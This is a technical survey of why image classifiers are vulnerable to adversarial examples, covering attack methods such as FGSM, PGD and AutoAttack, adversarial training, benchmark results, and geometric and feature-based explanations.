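# Why explanations of adversarial examples have split into separate kinds, and attempts to unify them

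## What adversarial examples are and the four kinds of explanation

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly, making the model's answer wrong without changing the correct answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, put them in different classes.

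Szegedy and other colleagues had reported the effect shortly before. They also found that several networks often misclassify the same altered image, even when the networks differ in design or learned from different data. More than a decade later, researchers still disagree about why either effect occurs. Their explanations rest on different kinds of evidence and may not all explain the same thing.

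### The formal definition

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose the answer for $x$ is the correct class $y$. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give, an attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ has made an adversarial example if

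$$\arg\max_k \, g_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The first condition means that the model errs. The third keeps the result a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. The second sets the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and it depends on how one measures size. Two measures (norms) dominate the field:

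$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the numbers in this field, shows how much the choice of norm matters. Its images are small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ is 3,072. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2 steps each. A perturbation that uses the full L-infinity budget on every value has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little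 without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or build the perturbation on another network and hope it carries over.

The formula does not require the correct answer to stay the same. Researchers choose $\epsilon$ small enough to make that likely and then assume it. This assumption usually holds for CIFAR-10, but not always. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images perturbed within 8/255 and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original label, including an image of a horse that people no longer agreed showed a horse. Their human study was small, so the 10% is a rough figure, but it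 means that some of the "errors" in this literature are not clearly errors.

### How attacks find the perturbation

There are too many allowed perturbations to try them all, so attackers use the gradient, as training does. The loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for the input $x$ with label $y$. Training uses the gradient to change the weights so that the loss falls, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the input so that the loss rises.

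The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For each value in the image, the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This is the worst possible perturbation within that limit if the loss is linear in the input. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used the method's success on real networks as part of its argument that networks are close to linear. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the perturbed digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Changes of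 this size are visible, but people still read the digits without difficulty.

One step is a poor guide where the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the budget. For the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack that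 relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

The conjecture depends on PGD having a usable gradient, which some networks don't provide. When a network is extremely confident, its loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all of its output scores by a constant. This restored the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions, and PGD then found adversarial examples, which the original network also misclassifies, for many images on which it had previously failed. Croce and Hein also found that PGD's results depend heavily on the step size the experimenter chooses.

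Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it whenever progress stalls. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores cannot flatten it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robustness than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. A good part of the early literature on defences had therefore overstated robustness because it relied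 on weak attacks.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed inputs generated against it as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

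The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, each training step runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so the case for the method rests on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images falls steadily.

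Adversarial training can fail, and it takes much more computation than normal training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same class, although the same networks could learn the task from unperturbed images. Networks trained against FGSM with a large perturbation budget resisted the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal step.

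Researchers score a model by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every attack tried. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, because attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, and stronger attacks can lower it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly (its clean accuracy), 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published defences, lists the model at 44.04%. The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as the number of steps. Accuracy under the 7-step attack was 64.2% when Mądry and colleagues computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy of the network instead of on the network itself.

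For a few models, robust accuracy also has a proven lower bound. RobustBench lists one network with a mathematical proof that 32.24% of the test images resist every perturbation within the budget. AutoAttack fails on 32.64% of the test images, so the true figure lies between the two. The network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and such low accuracy is the usual difficulty with provable defences.

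RobustBench had the following figures on 2 April 2026 for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (ranked first) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
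| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best entry has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in a trained network's internal activations, scores higher under AutoAttack but falls to second place under an attack adapted to it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 RobustBench models, names MeanSparse the most robust because it ranks models by AutoAttack alone. The leaderboard's order is better because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the adapted attack gives a tighter bound.

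The one-point gap in the table understates how much clean accuracy drops with robustness, because the robust model is larger than the ordinary one and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. The leading entry is almost six points behind the best ordinary classifier of any design, which Bunzel puts at 99.50%. Across the CIFAR-10 L-infinity entries for which he could find or approximate an ordinary network of the same design, the average drop was 7.59 points.

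### Four kinds of explanation

Two facts need explaining. An ordinarily trained network is right about 95% of the time, yet an attacker can defeat it on essentially every image. And after years of training networks directly against attacks, the best model's robust accuracy is still 20 points below its clean accuracy. The proposed explanations fall roughly into four kinds, which differ in where they place the cause.

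Some researchers look for an explanation in the shape of the data. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, and are usually assumed to lie near a low-dimensional set within it, called the data manifold. These researchers ask where adversarial examples lie relative to the manifold, and whether its shape leaves decision boundaries close to almost every natural image.

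A second group of explanations attributes adversarial examples to the features that models learn to rely on. Its central idea is the non-robust feature, a function of the input that predicts the label on ordinary data but stops doing so under a small perturbation. If such features are common in the data, a network that uses them has learned real and useful patterns, which contribute to both its accuracy and its vulnerability to attack.

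In architectural explanations, adversarial examples arise because some property of the network, such as its number of inputs, the near-linear response of its units, or its size, turns a small change in the input into a large change in the output. On this view, a different network trained on the same data could be much less vulnerable to them.

The remaining kind of explanation is based on models' behaviour, using only their outputs. Researchers study how adversarial errors relate to errors under random noise, when a perturbation made for one model also works on another (called transfer), how robust accuracy changes as models and datasets grow, and whether people make the same mistakes. These findings seldom establish a mechanism by themselves, but they constrain the mechanisms proposed in the other three kinds.

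This division is a way to sort the literature. The field has not agreed on it, surveys divide the explanations differently, and some papers belong to two groups. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al., 2014) is an early example. It mainly argues that networks are too linear, which is an explanation based on architecture. But it also compares classifiers to a Potemkin village that is convincing on naturally occurring data and exposed at points with low probability under the data distribution, which is an explanation based on the shape of the data.

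## Explanations from the shape of the data

Natural images fill little of the space of possible images because their values depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and an object's colours change together when the light changes. The manifold assumption is that the data manifold therefore has a dimension $k$ much smaller than $d$, the number of values in an image. At any photograph, there are about $k$ independent directions in which a small change gives another natural image, such as one with a truck slightly further to the left. The other $d-k$ directions lead off the manifold, and $d-k$ is called its codimension.

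Researchers cannot observe the manifold, so they approximate it, often with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) used codes of 16 numbers for MNIST's 784 values and 128 numbers for two of the CIFAR-10 classes. For two classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 150,528 values each, they used 3,584. They chose these code lengths themselves, so the lengths are not measurements of $k$. The data manifold is the same for every classifier, unlike a network's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a given class with high confidence.

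Training and test images lie near the manifold, so they constrain the decision boundary only there. A network can score perfectly with almost any boundary in the rest of the space. Manifold explanations differ over where the boundary goes away from the manifold and why it ends up so close to the data.

### Pockets and tilted boundaries

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the shortest perturbation $r$ (in the L2 norm) that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong answer $l$:

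$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^d .$$

Szegedy and colleagues found a very small adversarial perturbation for every image they tried. Random noise was much less harmful. One small MNIST network misclassified every training image after perturbations that changed each pixel by about 0.058 on average, but Gaussian noise five times as large made it misclassify only 5% of them. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits but which lie next to nearly every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which have zero total length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. On this account, the decision boundary encloses countless tiny regions around the data, and a small step in the right direction enters one.

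Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that the analogy with the rational numbers is at least coherent. They imagined a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but reverses its answer for every rational number. It classifies a randomly chosen number correctly with probability 1, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. They objected that nothing explains why training would produce such a strange rule. The pockets would also have to coincide across networks, because Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples fool networks trained separately on different images.

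Tanay and Griffin proposed a simpler explanation, in which the boundary can even be flat. The boundary separates the classes correctly where it crosses the manifold, but it crosses at a shallow angle, so it stays close to the data as it extends off the manifold. A short step off the manifold can then cross the boundary. Random noise rarely does, because a random step in a high-dimensional space usually has only a small component toward the boundary.

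They worked out the mathematics for linear classifiers. Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Any other linear boundary makes some angle with it, and a larger angle means that a shorter perturbation is enough to cross the boundary. Suppose that someone tilts the boundary from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ along a direction in which the data have variance $v$, and that their variance in the perpendicular direction that also matters to the classifier is $v_0$. If the data follow a normal distribution, the share of images whose classification changes is

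$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v}{v_0}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v}{v_0}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

When $v$ is a millionth of $v_0$, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the answer on only 0.2% of the images. If the tilt is at right angles to the line between the class averages, it also brings the boundary about six times closer to each average. Accuracy barely changes, so training for accuracy alone does little to prevent such a tilt.

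It also does not explain why training would tilt the boundary. Tanay and Griffin attributed the strongest tilts to overfitting, and found with a linear support vector machine that stronger regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler boundaries) removed them. Results from Szegedy and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. When they raised the penalty on a linear MNIST classifier ten-thousandfold, the distortion needed to defeat it rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%. Some of the vulnerability therefore came from directions that the classifier needed for accuracy. Tanay and Griffin allow for this with a separate category of adversarial examples that affect even the most accurate linear boundary.

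Deep networks are harder to analyse because their boundaries curve. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks produced networks whose adversarial examples lay closer to the manifold, as one would expect if the boundary tilted less.

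### Codimension

A boundary can also be close to the data in many directions at once. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, described the task of a robust classifier with a tube around the manifold $\mathcal{M}$, consisting of every point within the perturbation budget of it:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\epsilon} = \{x : \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M}) \leq \epsilon\}.$$

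A classifier needs to be right only on $\mathcal{M}$ to be accurate, but it has to be right throughout the tube to be robust. Because the manifold has $k$ dimensions and the tube has all $d$, good performance on the manifold is little evidence of good performance in most of the tube. The higher the codimension $d-k$, the more directions there are in which the decision boundary can pass through the tube.

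Adversarial training covers the tube badly, at least in the idealised version that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell analysed. In that version, training guarantees correct answers only within a ball around each training image. They proved that for a fixed number of images, the share of the tube inside these balls shrinks to zero as the codimension grows. For a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it, their formula shows that the balls fill at most $\pi/d$ of the tube, which is 0.6% when $d$ is 500. The theorem limits only what adversarial training guarantees, since a real network may well classify points outside the balls correctly.

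Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also ran experiments in which they placed two concentric circles, one per class, in spaces of increasing dimension. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose, even though the circles stayed the same and the training points covered them densely. When the researchers replaced the circles with two parallel sheets, networks trained against PGD with a budget of 1 still had adversarial examples at smaller budgets. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped but did not eliminate these adversarial examples.

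They also measured whether perturbations on the circles point straight off the manifold. The share within 10 degrees of perpendicular was 88% in codimension 1, 97% in codimension 10, 96% in codimension 100 and 93% in codimension 500. Randomly chosen directions would pass the same test about 11%, 41%, 92% and nearly 100% of the time, because a direction is more likely to be nearly perpendicular to a curve in a higher-dimensional space. The result is therefore strong evidence that perturbations tend to point off the manifold in codimensions 1 and 10, but hardly any evidence of this in codimension 500.

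High codimension supplies directions in which a decision boundary could come close to the data, but how close it comes depends on the learning method. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, resisted every attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tried on the parallel sheets. Its boundary stays halfway between the sheets because the region closest to each training point extends far off the manifold. They proved that it can need exponentially fewer training points than ball-based training for the same robustness. On MNIST it kept 78% accuracy on perturbed digits that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but those perturbations had been designed against the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it, although the altered digits began to look like the wrong class.

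### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues proposed a reason why network training in particular brings the boundary close to the manifold. A new network's boundary starts in a random position. Suppose it passes well above a region of the manifold that contains both cats and guacamole, and the network classifies everything below the boundary as guacamole. Training pushes the boundary down wherever a cat is misclassified and does nothing where guacamole is already classified correctly. Every push is towards the manifold, so within a few passes through the data the boundary lies almost along it. Shamir and colleagues call this the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary bends gently below the cats and above the guacamole.

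A decision boundary with shallow dimples is easier to learn than one that stands upright between the classes, provided that the network's output changes steeply off the manifold. That steepness also makes the network vulnerable. An attacker can move a cat image a tiny distance down through its dimple, into a large region that the network labels guacamole although nothing in it looks like guacamole. The perturbation resembles noise because the direction off the manifold has little to do with the direction from cats to guacamole. In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to bend more sharply, which may be why robust networks are less accurate.

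Shamir and colleagues could draw the boundary in two and three dimensions, where it clung and then dimpled as they describe. On CIFAR-10 they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, which fits the model. But it was already small before training began, so clinging explains only part of why the boundary is close to the images.

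Their main test on real images split perturbations into a part along the approximated manifold and a part off it. The table compares their measured ratio of a perturbation's full length to the length of its on-manifold part with the value for a random direction, $\sqrt{d/k}$. It also gives the distance an attack must move when restricted to the manifold, as a multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack.

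| Dataset | Ratio, random direction | Ratio, adversarial perturbation | Distance, on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

The on-manifold part contributed only 2% to 8% of a perturbation's effect on the network's scores, and attacks that had to stay off the manifold had to go at most 3% farther than unrestricted ones. These measurements all reflect one quantity, the fraction of the gradient's length that lies along the manifold, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Over such short distances a network is close to linear, as Shamir and colleagues assume. If only 1/5.59 of the gradient's length lies along the manifold, an attack confined to the manifold has to go about 5.59 times as far as an unrestricted one, and the other figures follow in the same way.

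That quantity exceeds the value for a random direction only on CIFAR-10. The dimpled manifold model predicts unusually steep slopes off the manifold, but on MNIST and ImageNet the slope is less steep than chance would give. An ideal classifier would ignore changes that lead off the manifold, since they carry no information about the class, and its ratio would be close to 1. The results still support the weaker claim that real networks react to such changes almost as strongly, per direction, as to changes along the manifold. Because there are so many more directions off the manifold, they account for most of any perturbation. This supports the codimension account more than it supports the dimpled manifold model.

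The approximation also adds doubt, because Shamir and colleagues took the manifold's direction from the rebuilt image and applied it at the original. This is reliable only if the manifold is nearly flat over the distance between the two images. For CIFAR-10, that distance averaged 7.88, many times the attack's budget of 0.5.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that adversarial examples exist on the manifold as well as off it, so a defence that projects each input back onto the manifold before classifying it would not remove them all. They built one dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random, so every image comes from a known formula with a few settings. For three real datasets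 (EMNIST handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CelebA faces), they approximated the manifold by training a separate VAE-GAN for each class, a generative network that turns a short code into an image of that class.

An ordinary attack changes the pixels. The on-manifold attack changes the code $z$ and lets the generator, $\mathrm{dec}$, produce the image:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(\theta, \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3 .$$

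Each generator models only one class, so an altered image should still belong to that class. The attack visibly changed an image's content, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, and networks misclassified the results. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and the attack usually changed their pixels more. The learned generators were imperfect, so some examples were not strictly on the manifold. A few letters were misshapen, and the generators' quality clearly limited the results on faces.

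Stutz and colleagues then measured how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold, using 4,377 ordinary examples on FONTS, and 3,837 ordinary and 667 on-manifold examples on EMNIST. For EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. The ordinary examples' distance from the manifold was almost the same as the length of the perturbation, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Here too, a random perturbation would give much the same result, because in 784 dimensions its component perpendicular to a 50-dimensional space has about 97% of its full length.

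Stutz and colleagues interpreted on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, because each is a plausible image of its class that the network gets wrong. Training on such examples improved accuracy on new images. The paper treated robustness to ordinary, off-manifold attacks as separate from generalisation, since giving a fixed network more training data raised its accuracy without reducing its robustness. Both on-manifold and off-manifold examples meet the formal definition of an adversarial example, but an explanation of one need not explain the other.

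*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) concludes that on-manifold attacks are also powerful, and that adversarial training, the usual defence, neglects them because it concentrates on directions off the manifold. This is a natural result of training against the shortest perturbations, which Shamir and colleagues found to lie almost entirely off the manifold.

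### Spheres and the inevitability theorems

Another explanation of adversarial examples does not depend on leaving the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3. For this task, Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound that links any classifier's error rate to the average distance between a point and the nearest error.

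The reason is that volume in high dimensions concentrates. Take a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$ in size. Over random points, any single coordinate follows a nearly normal distribution with mean zero and that standard deviation. Now suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere and that the errors form a cap, meaning all points whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold $t$. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so

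$$t \approx \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.10 .$$

A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it lies about 0.10 from the nearest error. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Although the classifier is right 99% of the time, a typical point is therefore about fourteen times closer to an error than to another typical point.

A cap is the best case for the classifier because, by the isoperimetric inequality, it has the fewest points within any given distance of it among all error sets of the same size. So whatever shape the errors have, at least half of the sphere lies within 0.10 of one. This distance grows slowly as accuracy improves, and even at an error rate of one in a million the typical distance is only 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained several network designs on the task and found that their errors came close to the theoretical limit. The networks were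 therefore about as robust on this dataset as their error rates allowed, and the errors alone were enough to explain their adversarial examples.

The bound does not constrain a classifier whose error rate is exactly zero, and the spheres can be classified without error. A classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no mistakes, and every point is 0.15 from its boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method learns a nearly perfect classifier for this task from a modest amount of data, even under attack. Nearest neighbours, which did well on parallel sheets, fails here. A random point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere and about 1.84 from another on its own, so its closest neighbour usually has the wrong label.

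Khoury and Hadfield-Menell described the spheres as under-sampled, and in their experiments they sampled the manifold densely so that networks would classify it perfectly. The two studies examine opposite cases. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, which leaves only one direction off the manifold and much room for mistakes on it, whereas the circles have one dimension and up to 500 directions off the manifold.

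*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument about spheres to the cube $[0,1]^d$, which contains all possible images. It shows that if a class takes up enough of the sphere or cube, nearly every point in the class is close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises related results for points spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube. However the space is divided into a few sets of non-negligible size, most of these points are near a set other than their own.

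Such theorems probably do not explain adversarial examples for photographs, because natural images are not spread evenly over the cube. If the images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, they take up none of the cube's volume, so the classes are too small for the theorems to apply. One could apply the argument within the manifold, but the result would then depend on the manifold's dimension $k$, and the errors would be on the manifold. Attacks on photographs mostly find errors off the manifold, which according to Shamir and colleagues are about a sixth as far away as errors on it.

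Another problem is that the theorems hold for every division of the space, including the division by correct answer. If they applied to photographs at the usual budgets, most photographs would have a close neighbour that truly shows something else, and the standard assumption that small budgets preserve the correct answer would be badly wrong. Experience with people suggests that this assumption is usually right, although nobody can compute a gradient attack on a person to check. It is safer to conclude that concentration makes rare errors dangerous wherever the data really do fill many dimensions. The theorems do not establish how many dimensions photographs fill, or how evenly, so this has to be measured.

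### Shaping the geometry inside a network

All this evidence comes from taking the data as given and observing where boundaries end up. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, intervened on the geometry instead, although they changed the arrangement of a network's internal activations and not the images. They trained the network one layer at a time. For each layer they computed the average squared distance between activations for images of different classes, $d_F$, and for images of the same class, $d_B$, and minimised

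$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta L_{CE} .$$

The first term keeps the ratio of the distances near a target $\alpha$, slightly above 1, so that each class stays compact and separate from the others. The second, weighted by $\beta$, is the ordinary classification loss, computed through a temporary output layer with fixed random weights. Once a layer is trained, its weights stay fixed, and no error signal passes back to it from later layers.

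Ren and colleagues' main network had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and they tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. It was about as accurate on clean images as an ordinarily trained network, and over ten runs it lost accuracy more slowly as they increased either FGSM perturbations or random noise. Predictions from deeper layers were more robust than those from shallower ones. The variance of the activations declined more slowly across the minor directions in the ordinary network than in theirs, and they argue that this leaves nearby inputs with widely scattered activations and makes the ordinary network fragile.

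The experiment gives some reason to think that compact, well-separated classes protect a network, but the evidence is too weak to justify the word "origin". FGSM takes a single step, and networks that resist it have often failed against PGD. The hidden units also use the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs and can weaken the gradient that FGSM needs. The comparison with ordinary training changes several things at once, including the loss, the layer-by-layer schedule and the random output layers. Ren and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ within their method, which isolates the geometry somewhat better, but testing those networks against a stronger attack would be more informative.

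## Explanations from the features that models learn

Tanay and Griffin attributed the strongest boundary tilts to overfitting, which would make them an accident of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that vulnerability can also come from non-robust features, faint, noise-like patterns that predict the class both in the training set and in new photographs.

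### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this account, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label, and $\gamma$-robustly useful if some of that correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

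$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \, f(x)\big] \geq \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} y \, f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma, \qquad \rho, \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ well above zero, but an attacker can make its correlation with the true label negative, so that on average it indicates the wrong class.

Average brightness can be such a feature. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image averages 0.51 in one class and 0.49 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. A single value barely helps to tell the classes apart. Averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.0036, so the average falls on the correct side of 0.5 for 99.7% of images, and the scaled feature has a usefulness of 0.94. An attacker with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 can shift every value, and therefore the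 average, by 0.031, which is about three times the distance from either class average to the midpoint. The feature's correlation with the label then drops to -2.01, and the feature is wrong on practically every image. If the class averages were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the correlation under the same attack would be 0.69, and brightness would be a robust feature.

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as the sign of a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training favours any useful feature, robust or not, while adversarial training penalises those that an attacker can reverse. On their account, networks trained separately on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses these features in one network will often transfer to another.

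### The Gaussian model

To study this mathematically, Ilyas and colleagues used two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance, $x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \Sigma)$. A learner that fits the distributions by maximum likelihood classifies a point by

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\big).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the class difference in each direction by the variance there, so a tiny but reliable difference gets a large weight. The classifier therefore measures distance relative to the data's spread (the Mahalanobis distance), while the attacker's budget uses ordinary L2 distance. In directions where the data vary little, a step can be small in L2 distance but large in Mahalanobis distance.

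Suppose a classifier can use two measurements to separate two classes. In the first, the class means are +2 and -2 and the standard deviation is 1. In the second, the means are +0.1 and -0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Either measurement alone classifies 97.7% of points correctly. The maximum-likelihood classifier gets 99.8% by giving the second measurement 20 times the weight of the first, but this leaves each class mean only 0.20 from the boundary, compared with 2 if it used the first measurement alone. As in Tanay and Griffin's account, the boundary has tilted along a direction of low variance, but here the tilt makes the classifier more accurate.

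Training against an attacker leaves the estimated means unchanged and replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's budget. Ilyas and colleagues proved this for small budgets, using a slightly relaxed version of the problem. The added multiple of the identity matrix $I$ makes the learner treat every direction as noisier than it is, which matters most for narrow ones. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$ in the example, the weight on the narrow measurement falls to about half the weight on the wide one. Each class mean is now 1.83 from the boundary, and accuracy is 98.0%.

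A further theorem gives the loss that an attacker adds when a penalty of weight $C$ on the size of the perturbation replaces the fixed budget. If the data have variances $v_1, \dots, v_d$ along their main directions, the added loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C v_i - 1}\right)^2 - d .$$

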